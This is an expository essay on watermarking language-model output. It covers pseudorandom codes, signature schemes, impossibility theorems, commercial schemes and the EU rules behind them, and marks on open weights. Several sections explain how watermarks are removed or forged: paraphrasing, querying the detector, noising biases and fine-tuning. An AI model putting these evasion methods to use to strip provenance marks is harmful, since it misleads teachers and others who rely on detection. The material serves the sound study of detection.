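An answer that is too short or too predictable never reaches the security level and is left unmarked. This is unavoidable because if a prompt has only about 1,000 likely answers, a user can send it a few hundred thousand times and see whether some answers come up more often than they should. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that if a scheme marks answers with t bits of entropy, someone can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t.

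The long opening also makes the scheme fragile. If someone changes one word of it, every later u comes out wrong. A refined version starts a new opening whenever enough fresh entropy has built up, so the detector can work from any long, intact stretch of text. Suppose the text carries one bit of entropy per word, so an opening takes about 128 words. An editor who changes one word in twenty at random leaves a given run of 128 words untouched with probability about 1 in 700.

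Watermarks that use short contexts, like Aaronson's, survive more editing, but short contexts recur more often. Christ and Gunn (2024) quantify this trade-off in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. If the PRF reads the previous ℓ bits, the watermark survives only when the editor changes far fewer than one bit in ℓ, and a context recurs after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) answers, or about 1,000 answers for a 20-bit context.

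### Codes that look random

Christ and Gunn avoided the trade-off with a new kind of error-correcting code, called a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors introduced in transit. This redundancy creates a pattern that anyone can see, so an ordinary code cannot provide an undetectable watermark. A pseudorandom code hides the pattern from anyone who lacks the key. Its codewords are computationally indistinguishable from random bits, even to an adversary who collects as many of them as is feasible. A detector that has the key can still recognise a codeword after some of its bits have changed.

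The pattern consists of secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions, for example 12, 305, 871, 1,440 and 1,902, and in a codeword the bits at those positions add up to an even number. To make a codeword, the encoder picks a random string that satisfies every check and then flips each bit with some fixed probability. The detector counts how many checks a string satisfies. A string that has nothing to do with the key satisfies about half of them. (The string of all zeros would satisfy every check, so the full scheme adds a fixed random mask to each codeword and removes it before counting.)

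Suppose that the deliberate noise and the editing together flip each bit with probability η. A check on t bits still holds if an even number of its bits have flipped. To find the probability of that, replace each flipped bit by −1 and each unflipped bit by +1, and multiply. The product is +1 if the number of flips is even and −1 if it is odd. Each factor is 1 − 2η on average, so the product is (1 − 2η)^t on average. But this average is also the probability of an even number minus the probability of an odd number. Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

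Pr[check holds] = (1 + (1 − 2η)^t) / 2.

When each check uses t = 5 bits and a fraction η = 0.1 of the codeword's bits are wrong, a check is satisfied with probability (1 + 0.8^5)/2 ≈ 0.664. Out of 1,000 checks, the damaged codeword satisfies about 664. An unrelated string satisfies about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 · 1/4) ≈ 16, so the codeword is more than ten standard deviations above chance. Each check's five bits come from all over the string, so no long stretch has to survive.

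But checks on five bits would be too easy to find. A codeword with 1,000 independent checks must be longer than 1,000 bits. A 2,000-bit codeword has about 265 trillion sets of five positions, and someone with a large computer could try them all on a collection of codewords. Checks on ten bits raise the number of sets to about 3 × 10^26, but then the damaged codeword satisfies only about 554 of the 1,000 checks, 3.4 standard deviations above chance. Christ and Gunn let t, the number of bits in each check, grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is about as fast as it can grow if the detector must tolerate a constant rate of errors.

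Without the deliberate noise, an adversary could collect a few thousand codewords and find the checks by solving linear equations. The noise makes security depend on the hardness of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). The problem starts with a public table of random bits and a secret list of its columns. Each row gives a 0 if its bits in the secret columns add up to an even number and a 1 if they add up to an odd number. A fixed fraction of these results is then flipped at random. The LPN assumption is that nobody can feasibly tell the final results from random bits, even with the table. Christ and Gunn build the table so that the results satisfy the secret checks before any are flipped, and prove that for suitable sizes the table is still statistically almost the same as a random one.

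Their proof needs a strong form of LPN, in which even attacks that take time 2^√n fail, where n is the length of the secret. Ordinary LPN is enough if they also assume that a check hidden in random data is hard to find. This second assumption was false for the parameters in the first version of the paper, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out, so they changed the parameters. They also closed a gap in the proof that long watermarked texts survive editing. Ghentiyala and Guruswami showed in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) that other assumptions work too. But *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) shows that no general construction can build such a code from a standard tool like public-key encryption, used as a sealed component.

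### Writing a codeword into text

To watermark an answer, the server draws a fresh codeword and makes each bit of the text match the corresponding bit of the codeword as often as the model's probabilities allow. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.3 to a 1. If the codeword bit is 0, the server writes 0. If it is 1, the server writes 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The codeword's bits look like fair coin tosses, so overall the server still writes 1 30% of the time. The text and the codeword agree at 80% of such positions. When the model's probability is 0.5 they always agree, and when it is 0.01 they agree only 51% of the time.

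The detector counts how many checks the bits of the text satisfy, without needing the prompt or the model. Each answer has its own codeword, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and comparing them reveals nothing about the watermark.

The model's own certainty therefore damages the codeword before anyone edits the text. Independent sources of damage combine by multiplying their factors 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate of each source. If every bit had a 0.3 probability of being 1, the flip rate would be 0.2 and the factor 0.6. An editor who flips a tenth of the bits contributes a factor of 0.8, for a combined factor of 0.48. A check on five bits then holds with probability (1 + 0.48^5)/2 ≈ 0.513. Out of 1,000 checks, the text satisfies about 513, which is less than one standard deviation above chance. Reaching three standard deviations would take about 14,000 checks and an even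 longer string of bits. The theorem covers any constant rate of random substitutions below one half, but only if there is enough text with enough entropy, and in practice that much text may not be available.

Deleted words are harder to handle than replaced ones, because each deletion shifts everything after it. Christ and Gunn spread each bit of the codeword over a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. When a few bits go missing, the blocks shift slightly, but most of the majorities stay the same. This works for random deletions in text that doesn't repeat its words too often.

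The same approach works for other media. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise, so the server can derive that noise from a codeword, and the detector can estimate the noise from the finished image. Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song used this in 2024 to build a watermark that *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) calls the first provably undetectable one for image models. In practice, its most robust setting uses checks that each involve only three bits, and an attacker can find these checks by trying every triple of positions.

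### Editors who don't edit at random

Someone removing a watermark will try to choose the edits that damage it most. In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra built a code that tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even in the worst possible places. But the code uses a large alphabet of symbols, and each word must carry enough entropy to select one. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), Christ, Golowich and colleagues put the entropy of realistic text at only about one bit per word, which is far too little.

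The early proofs also assumed that the editor had never seen another watermarked text. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024; presented at STOC 2025) dropped this assumption. Its adversary can request codewords, submit strings to the detector, and use what it learns to plan the next edit. The security definition compares the real detector with an ideal one that keeps a list of the codewords it has issued and accepts a string only if it is close to one of them. The code is secure if the adversary can't tell the two detectors apart. To achieve this, the encoder uses a PRF to compute a tag that nobody can produce without the key, and includes the tag in what it encodes. The PRF also supplies the encoder's random choices, so the detector can rebuild the original codeword and reject anything too far from it.

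All these codes hide patterns that involve only about log n of a codeword's n bits, because errors would destroy a larger one. An attacker can find such a pattern in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but may be feasible at practical lengths. In December 2025, Christ, Golowich and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this weakness. They start with an ordinary code such as Reed–Solomon, shuffle the positions in a secret order, relabel the symbols at each position by a secret rule, and replace some symbols with random ones. They conjecture that the result looks random, even to attackers with far more time than n^(log n). If it does, the watermark survives a constant rate of worst-case edits in text with a realistic, constant amount of entropy per token. It even survives an editor with unlimited computing power who knows the key, so a company could publish its detector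 without making removal any easier.

The conjecture is new and few people have tried to break it, so it deserves less trust than LPN. The paper derives it from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles" and shows that it would fail for some codes if any one of the three disguises were missing. The tolerance for edits is also small. In the proven bound, it shrinks roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the permitted rate of edits by about 128. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies the case where the model has very little choice, which matters most for program code and factual answers.

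### Signatures inside the text

An archive of every prompt and answer would settle disputes about removed and forged watermarks, but people would lose privacy. Song and Shahabi instead use an imaginary archive as a standard for judging watermarks. A fixed rule determines from the archive whether a text counts as the model's, for instance because it shares a long enough passage with some answer. A watermark is faithful to the rule if no feasible adversary can find a text on which the detector and the rule disagree. A disagreement is a robustness failure if the detector misses a text that the rule attributes to the model, and a false alarm if the detector flags a text that the rule does not. A court or a school can read the rule and decide whether it is fair before relying on the detector.

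In 2023 Aaronson did not know how to build a watermark that anyone could check but only the company could insert. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) does this by hiding a digital signature in the text. The server generates a passage, signs it with its private key, and embeds the signature's bits in the words that follow. For each bit, it samples possible continuations until a public hash function of the new words gives the right value, which takes two attempts on average. A reader extracts the bits with the same hash function and checks the signature with the public key. The company therefore can't lie about the result, and anyone trying to falsely attribute text to its model would have to forge a signature.

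A common elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits long, so embedding it at one bit of entropy per word takes at least 512 words in addition to the passage it signs. If elliptic curves turn out to be insecure, the replacement will need even more. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum standards, is about 19,000 bits long and would need at least about 19,000 words at that rate, the length of a short novella.

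A signature also fails if a single character of the signed passage changes, which is an advantage when attributing quotations. Suppose a model writes "The minister did not take the bribe" and someone deletes "not". A robust watermark would survive the deletion, so its detector would attribute the libel to the model. A signature would fail on the altered sentence, but it would also fail on an essay that a student copied from the model with one word changed. Christ and Gunn therefore gave their watermark two detectors. The secret detector tolerates editing, so it can catch the student. The public detector looks for a signature hidden in the codeword and reports only passages that the model wrote verbatim.

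In February 2026, Lin and colleagues combined resistance to editing with resistance to forgery, two months after Song and Shahabi had conjectured that something similar was possible. In their definition, a text counts as a forgery only if it is far from everything the model wrote for the adversary. They use a property-preserving hash, a short digest from which anyone can work out whether two strings differ in more than a set number of places. The server signs the digest of a passage, then hides the digest and signature in the text that follows, using a code that survives editing. The reader checks the signature and compares the digest with the current passage. A slightly edited passage passes, but to get a very different one accepted, an adversary would have to forge a signature or break the hash.

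The altered sentence about the minister would still pass, since it is close to what the model wrote. Lin and colleagues deal with this by letting the reader recover the original text from the digest and the edited passage. The scheme works only for substitutions, so it would handle "did now take" but has no guarantee for a deleted word, which shifts everything after it. It is undetectable and can be checked without a secret, but the proofs cover only sufficiently long texts, and fitting a digest and a signature into an ordinary answer is at least as hard as fitting in a signature alone.

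### What no watermark can withstand

All the robustness theorems limit how much the editor may change. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked what happens without a limit. They call a watermark strong if no feasible adversary can remove it without making the text noticeably worse, and they proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The adversary can judge quality, meaning that it can tell whether a given answer to the prompt is as good as the watermarked one.
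- The adversary can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes lead from any good answer to a practically random good answer.

Under these assumptions, for every watermark, some efficient adversary can turn a marked answer into one that is at least as good and almost certainly unmarked. The adversary doesn't need a key or need to know which scheme the company uses, and it can be much weaker than the model that wrote the text.

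A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. A student needs only some essay that would get the same grade as the marked one, not a paraphrase of it, and nearly all such essays are unmarked. The second assumption means little if a prompt has just one good answer, but such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark anyway. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one.

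Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sandcastles in the Storm* that the theorem's assumptions do not hold in practice. They could trace every text back to its original even after hundreds of changes, and the best automatic judge matched human judgments of quality only 77% of the time. Attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% when counting only texts that people judged to be still good. These results are a fair objection to reading the theorem as a description of what cheats could do in early 2025. They are a weaker objection to its long-term message, because the failures came from the judges and editing tools of the time, and such tools keep improving.

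Zhang and colleagues themselves think weaker watermarks are useful. A mark that survives copying and light editing helps developers keep machine-written text out of their training data, and makes cheating and disinformation harder. How much harder depends on the scheme and the attacker. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that an undetectable watermark cannot be completely unremovable if users can dictate how an answer begins. But they calculated that their general removal method would have raised the price of an 8,000-token GPT-4 answer from $0.48 to about $960. Cheaper methods exist for most schemes, but Aaronson points to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects watermarking to do more good than harm anyway. That seems right for students in a hurry and for spammers who work in bulk, but watermarking gives no protection against someone who has a comparable model without a watermark.

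### Marking ideas

Aaronson's open question about what he calls semantic watermarking is whether a watermark could mark the ideas in a text instead of its words, so that it would survive a paraphrase or a translation. An early attempt, *SemStamp* (2023), works on whole sentences. A language model can represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that mean nearly the same thing. SemStamp divides the space of these lists into regions and has the model write each sentence again until its list falls in a permitted region. A paraphrase usually stays in the same region, so the mark remains.

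The impossibility theorem also applies to such watermarks, because the theorem's adversary is allowed to change the meaning as long as the quality stays the same. A student can accept a change in meaning, but a propagandist who wants to spread one particular claim has to keep that claim, and so might be unable to remove a watermark tied to it.

Nobody has proved that a watermark in a text's ideas is robust, as has been done for watermarks under edits. There is no agreed measure of how far apart two arguments are, as there is for how many words two texts share, and without one the robustness game has no rule for deciding who wins. Ideas also have less entropy than wording. A prompt may allow millions of wordings but only a handful of sensible arguments, which leaves a few bits per paragraph for a mark.

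## Text watermarks in commercial chatbots

The text watermarks used in commercial chatbots are related to Aaronson's scheme rather than to pseudorandom codes. In December 2025, Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had never deployed his method. He said Google had put an extremely similar one into its chatbot Gemini but was "stingy" with access to the detector, which people had to apply to use. Many of his faculty colleagues were begging him for a way to detect student cheating, and he had little to offer them. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced text watermarks, because a European law now required them.

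### Google's tournament

Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The server picks each token through a knockout tournament. It samples many candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token appears many times among them. For each round, a pseudorandom function of the key, the last few tokens and the candidate assigns that candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, a coin toss settles ties, and the server outputs the final winner. The detector recomputes these bits for every token in a text. About half of them are 1 in unmarked text, and more than half are 1 in marked text.

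A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate how each round changes the probabilities instead. Call a token's probability p, and let Q be the combined probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. A token with a 0 can win a match only if both candidates have a 0, which has probability (1 − Q)². Its share of those wins is p/(1 − Q), so its new probability is p(1 − Q). The tokens with a 1 win all the other matches, which have probability 1 − (1 − Q)² = Q(2 − Q). One such token's share is p/Q, which gives p(2 − Q). If b is the token's own bit, both results fit one formula:

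p′ = p(1 + b − Q).

Averaged over all keys, b and Q are both 1/2, so p′ averages to p and the round is distortion-free. Suppose "river", "road" and "wall" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their bits are 0, 1 and 1. Then Q is 0.5, and the round changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Another key would raise the probability of "river". Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that the watermark is weaker when the entropy is lower. For example, a token with probability 0.94 fills nearly every place in the tournament and wins whatever its bits are.

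Each round also makes the output somewhat less varied. If two equally likely tokens have different bits, their probabilities become 75% and 25% after one round, and after many rounds one of them has nearly all the probability. The operator sets the number of rounds to balance the strength of the watermark against the variety of the answers.

Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving the watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and comparing how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Over nearly 20 million responses, the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that watermarking doesn't make single answers worse, but it is little evidence about variety, because a user who rates one answer cannot see whether a second request would have produced the same one.

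Google has released the SynthID-Text code, so any developer can watermark a model's text with their own key. Developers cannot use the code to check text for Gemini's watermark, because Google keeps Gemini's key secret.

### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that a machine generated or manipulated it. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

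In June 2026 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply. According to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), the code makes an imperceptible watermark a basic requirement. An image file can carry a signed note about its origin in its metadata, but free text loses such a note when someone copies it, so a watermark is almost the only practical way to mark it.

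Anthropic signed the code in July, one of about 190 signatories. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, announced that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text and traced the approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every model launched on or after 2 August, in its apps, coding tool and API, and to adding the mark to older models. The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to restrict it to one region.

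OpenAI followed on 5 October with a more cautious plan. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarks as early technology with significant limitations. The company said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026). The watermark is off by default in the API, but customers anywhere can turn it on for some models.

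The law removes part of the reason OpenAI gave for shelving Aaronson's prototype. If every provider that serves Europe has to mark its text, none of them can win European customers by leaving the mark out. Elsewhere, a provider that marks its text can still lose customers to one that doesn't. For example, an American who dislikes Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT, which does not mark text outside the EU by default.

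### Keeping the answers varied

With a fixed key, Aaronson's scheme always picks the same token after the same context, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. This matters a great deal to someone who asks for ten ideas and to programs that generate many solutions and keep the best, but hardly at all to someone who wants one letter. Three designs from 2026 restore some of the variety in different ways.

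Meta's researchers added a second key in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), introduced in May. For every token, the server chooses between the two keys at random, taking the second with probability α, and applies Aaronson's rule with the chosen key. When two words are equally likely, the keys give different words in half of all contexts, and the server's random choice decides between them. In the other half, both keys give the same word, so the word is fixed.

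The detector doesn't know which key the server used for each token. It computes the score under both and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. The key that was not used contributes only noise. Let d be the average amount by which a marked token would beat an unmarked one under a single key. With two keys the lead per token shrinks to θd, where

θ = α² + (1 − α)²,

and the standard deviation of the noise shrinks to √θ. The lead measured in standard deviations is therefore smaller by a factor of √θ, and the detector needs 1/θ times as much text to make up for it. Switching evenly between the keys doubles the required length, while using the second key for one token in ten adds only about 22%.

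OpenAI's design, textGrain, limits how much the watermark reduces variety in the text. Two of its designers, Xiang Li and Weijie Su, had earlier worked out a better detection score for Aaronson's scheme. Li gave an example to the Chinese journalist Fan Xiaoli for the article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely after "The weather today is very", half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely across all keys, and the server can still choose either one under any single key.

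Call the next token W and the pseudorandom numbers from the key K. The budget β, between 0 and 1, limits the share of the token's entropy that the key may use up on average:

H(W) − H(W | K) ≤ β · H(W).

H(W | K) is the entropy left once the key is fixed. At β = 0 there is no watermark, and Aaronson's scheme corresponds to β = 1. In Li's example, fixing the key lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.88. The left side of the inequality also measures the average evidence that one token gives to an ideal detector that knows the model's probabilities. Each bit of evidence therefore lowers the text's entropy for a fixed key by one bit. Odds of 100 to 1 require about 6.6 bits of evidence, so such a detector needs on average about 56 choices like the one between "warm" and "cold".

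The software has to find the probabilities that give the strongest signal within the budget, for a vocabulary of well over 100,000 tokens. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving goods at the lowest cost, and first groups the tokens into blocks to keep the calculation small. Jiqizhixin retells an example from OpenAI's technical report. After "The morning was", the candidates are warm (0.30), cold (0.25), mild (0.15), and calm, sunny and bright (0.10 each). The key forms three blocks:

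- warm and calm, with a combined probability of 0.40
- cold and sunny, with 0.35
- mild and bright, with 0.25

It then changes the blocks' probabilities to 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The server draws the second block and picks a word from it in proportion to the original probabilities, so "cold" is still two and a half times as likely as "sunny". The entropy of the whole choice drops from 2.43 to 1.96 bits, a loss of about a fifth. The budget holds only on average over keys, so the loss can exceed it for a particular key and word.

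Mistral, a French AI company, published its design on 2 December. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a server that holds up to 64 keyrings, each with several keys. For each request, the server secretly picks a keyring at random and uses it with Aaronson's rule. With 64 keyrings, two requests with the same prompt get the same keyring only one time in 64, so the answers usually differ. This makes detection harder. If the detector tries all 64 keyrings, an unwatermarked text has 64 chances to match by accident, so keeping the overall false positive rate at 0.1% means raising the threshold for each keyring from about 3.1 to 4.2 standard deviations. The server can also mix a little private randomness into the keyed random numbers, which makes the answers more varied but weakens detection.

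Mistral proved the guarantees of its method in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It proved, among other things, that each token follows the model's own distribution and that the detector, TextOrca, reports a conservative p-value, one that never overstates the evidence. Both guarantees assume that the keyed numbers are random, an assumption that rests on the pseudorandom function. The p-value guarantee matters more to anyone who might be accused, because the usual formulas have produced far too many false alarms on repetitive text. A proof in Lean cannot help detect the watermark after someone has changed the words of a text.

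### What the tests measured

| Test | Tokens | False positive target | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, psychology | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| textGrain, unedited text in the editing test | 400 | 1% | 92% |
| textGrain, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 400 | 1% | 66% |
| textGrain, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 400 | 1% | 17% |
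| Keyrings with TextOrca | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

Replacing a tenth of the tokens weakens the watermark by more than a tenth, because each replaced token also spoils the scores of the next few. In Aaronson's scheme, which uses five-token stretches, 59% of the stretches survive if someone replaces one token in ten at random, and 24% survive if they replace one in four.

OpenAI described detection rates as "substantially lower" for mathematics than for psychology, since a derivation leaves little choice of words. Qin, Tu and colleagues found the same weakness more widely in *EntroBench*, an independent study that tested eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. The methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels.

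Mistral reported a false positive rate ten times lower than OpenAI's, but the two results are not directly comparable because the companies used different models and texts and may have given up different amounts of variety. Mistral also compared methods on the same model, with the same loss of variety, and Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer version of TextSeal. In OpenAI's comparisons, textGrain matched or beat every other method tested, including SynthID-Text, and in Meta's, TextSeal beat SynthID-Text. All three companies ran their own comparisons, and none found a rival's method better than its own. Mistral's most convincing finding, which concerns only detection, is that TextOrca recognised more marked answers than Meta's own detector did on identical TextSeal outputs.

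Students often paste a few machine-written paragraphs into their own essays. Suppose a 3,000-token essay contains 300 watermarked tokens, and each raises the score by 0.5 on average, as it would if the model had two equally likely options at every step. The watermark then adds about 150 to the score, but the score of a 3,000-token essay has a standard deviation of √3,000, or about 55. The essay scores only 2.7 standard deviations above the average for essays without watermarked text, and about 1 in 300 of those would score as high by chance.

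Sander and colleagues have the detector search for marked passages inside the document. In the 300 tokens alone, the same lead of 150 would arise by chance about twice in 10^14 tries. Searching all of the roughly 4.5 million possible passages in a 3,000-token essay raises the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 10 million. In Meta's tests, this search found the marked part with confidence when it made up a tenth of the document, while detectors that scored the whole document failed.

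All of these companies also checked whether watermarking affected quality. Meta collected 6,000 comparisons by human judges in five languages and found no perceptible difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. OpenAI found no meaningful loss on benchmarks for its model Astra, and Mistral found no significant difference either.

### Who may run the detectors

OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or the conversation. The company kept the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Li gave Fan a second reason, that attackers with unlimited access could use the detector to check when their edits had removed the mark. The key is kept secret for the same reason.

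Anthropic has promised a detection API, and its help page acknowledges that the Code of Practice requires it to help outsiders detect the watermark. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about AI, found on 6 November that the detector was still in private preview. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for the watermark.

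The code therefore conflicts with the security of these schemes. Detection helps the public only if the public can use the detector, but any user could be an attacker. Limits on the number of queries reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a patient cheat can ask friends to submit the text too. Cryptographers have designed watermarking codes to withstand an adversary who can query the detector, but these codes exist only in theory so far and need long texts.

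There is also no shared detector. Each company has its own key and algorithm, so a teacher would have to submit an essay to every provider. If four detectors each independently flag 1% of honest essays by mistake, together they flag nearly 4%.

### What a result proves

A missing mark does not show that a person wrote the text. The writer may have used ChatGPT outside the EU, an API whose customer left the watermark off, an older model, or an open model running on a laptop. The text may also be too short or contain too many formulas to carry a detectable mark, or a paraphrasing tool may have removed it.

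A mark does not show that a machine wrote the text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) relayed Anthropic's warning that a text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. The risk is small for proofreading, because when a model copies a sentence and changes one comma, nearly every token is certain, which leaves few choices that can carry the watermark. The risk is greater for translation, because the model chooses every word. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text is fully marked even though the ideas and argument are entirely the student's own.

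An intermediate case is the student who asks for better English and gets back a text with half the sentences rewritten. Li conceded to Fan that a token-level watermark can't distinguish such a text from one the model wrote alone, because the detector measures only how the words relate to the key. OpenAI had worried about such users for years. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported the company's concern that watermarking might harm people who use its models for benign purposes, particularly non-native English speakers.

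### How users reacted

Some users objected to the watermark itself. The technology blogger John Gruber called Claude's version a "perversion of writing". Three days after Anthropic published its explanation on 14 August, Gruber (2026) replied in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* to critics who had accused him of misunderstanding how models choose words.

Gruber points out that models draw words partly at random because always taking the most likely word makes the prose too predictable. A distortion-free watermark keeps the benefit of this randomness because it doesn't change the odds of each word. The mathematics doesn't settle whether a company should hide a signal in text that its customers will publish under their own names.

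Two analysts quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, predicted that employees would avoid watermarks by turning to tools their employers haven't approved. An academic in the same article expected most people to carry on as before, and those with more technical knowledge to edit their text or choose a model without a watermark.

### Catching students

Faculty asked Aaronson for a way to catch cheating, and they need one. CEPA, a think tank, cites a University of Reading experiment in which researchers submitted exam answers written entirely by AI for real assessments, and 94% went undetected. A detector that caught only careless students would still improve on that.

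False accusations limit how a university can use a watermark detector. Checking 10,000 honest essays produces 100 false accusations at a false positive rate of 1%, and 10 at a rate of 0.1%. Suppose instead that 500 of the 10,000 essays are unedited output from a watermarked chatbot. At OpenAI's rates for 400-token psychology texts, the detector flags 475 of them along with 95 honest essays, so one accusation in six is false. If the 500 students who cheated each replace a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 85 of their essays and still flags 95 honest ones.

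False accusations are easier to avoid with longer essays. An essay of 1,500 words has about 2,000 tokens, five times as many as in OpenAI's longest test. If the evidence grows with the square root of the length, the detector would catch most unedited chatbot essays even at a threshold that flags only one honest essay in a million. The real gain is probably smaller, since going from 200 to 400 tokens helped OpenAI's detector less than this rule predicts. At the same threshold, the detector would catch only about one in twenty chatbot essays with a quarter of the words replaced. A university can therefore protect honest students quite well if it accepts that it will miss most students who spend an hour replacing words with a thesaurus or a minute using a paraphrasing tool.

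Li expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste without changing anything. Many cheats probably do that, so a watermark could still deter a good number of them. As of early December 2026 it hardly can, because an American student's ChatGPT essay normally carries no mark, and although a European student's may carry one, an ordinary teacher cannot run the detector. If access to the detector widens, schools should probably follow the advice in Fan's article and treat a detected mark only as a reason for a person to look more closely, for instance by asking the student for drafts and talking through the argument.

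## Copied, distilled and openly released models

The watermarks in commercial chatbots all depend on sampling software that runs on the company's server. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, gives up control over sampling. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can draw each token with an ordinary random number generator, which leaves no watermark in the text. In 2023 Aaronson told Filan it was an open question whether a developer could put a watermark in public weights that nobody could remove without practically retraining the whole model.

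### A secret in the last layer

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and colleagues gave the first watermark for openly released models with a proof of robustness. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. Part of the score can be a bias, which is the same in every context. The developer adds a secret random number to each token's bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and keeps these numbers as the key.

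Let w be the list of original biases, Δ the list of secret numbers and n the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The published model has the biases w + Δ. To check a suspected copy with biases z, the developer computes

(z − w) · Δ,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For an exact copy, this gives the sum of the squares of the secret numbers, about nε². For biases that have nothing to do with the key, it gives roughly 0.

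Suppose someone tries to erase the mark by adding a list of changes u to the biases. The result becomes about nε² + u · Δ. Someone who doesn't know Δ can't choose u to make u · Δ negative, so it is as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size is ε times the length of u. Cancelling nε² therefore takes a u of length about nε, while the mark's length is about ε√n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the eraser has to change the biases by roughly 220 times as much as the developer did (the theorem gives a slightly smaller factor). The proof measures quality by the distance from the original biases, and by that measure such a large change ruins the model.

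The developer can also detect the mark from text alone. The detector adds up the secret numbers of the tokens in the text, counting each distinct token once. In unmarked text with T distinct tokens, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation ε√T. The marked model is more likely to produce tokens with positive numbers, and if it always had very many equally likely options, the sum would average Tε². With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, that would be five standard deviations above zero. Real text offers fewer options, so the sum is typically closer to zero. Unlike Aaronson's scheme, this one permanently changes the model's probabilities and favours the same tokens in every context.

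The proof assumes that an eraser who has seen the published biases has no better guess at the original ones than the published ones themselves, and that, as far as the eraser can tell, errors in that guess are equally likely in every direction. Some limit on the eraser's knowledge is unavoidable, because a person who knows enough about good text could ignore the published model and train another. The proof for text also covers only erasers who change just the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other changes would not help much.

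The tests used OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two open models from 2022, with answers of about 300 tokens. At ε = 0.5 or more, the detector recognised at least 80% of the smaller model's answers. The strongest attack tested added random noise to the biases of the larger model. Noise strong enough to lower the detection rate to 50% also lowered the text's quality score, assigned by another language model, to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. But the proof already assumes that attackers make uninformed changes such as random noise, so this test could not show what a better-informed attacker would do.

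### Fine-tuning

Later work found two ways an attacker can know more about a model's original values. The first is trivial because, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out, many open models have no biases in the last layer. If a developer adds some to carry a mark, anyone can tell that the original values were all zero and delete the added biases.

The other way is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new text. The original model learned from ordinary text, so ordinary text contains information about the original biases. If the mark makes the model use "however" too often, further training on ordinary text moves the word back towards its natural frequency. Fine-tuning requires no key, and the person doing it may not know the mark exists.

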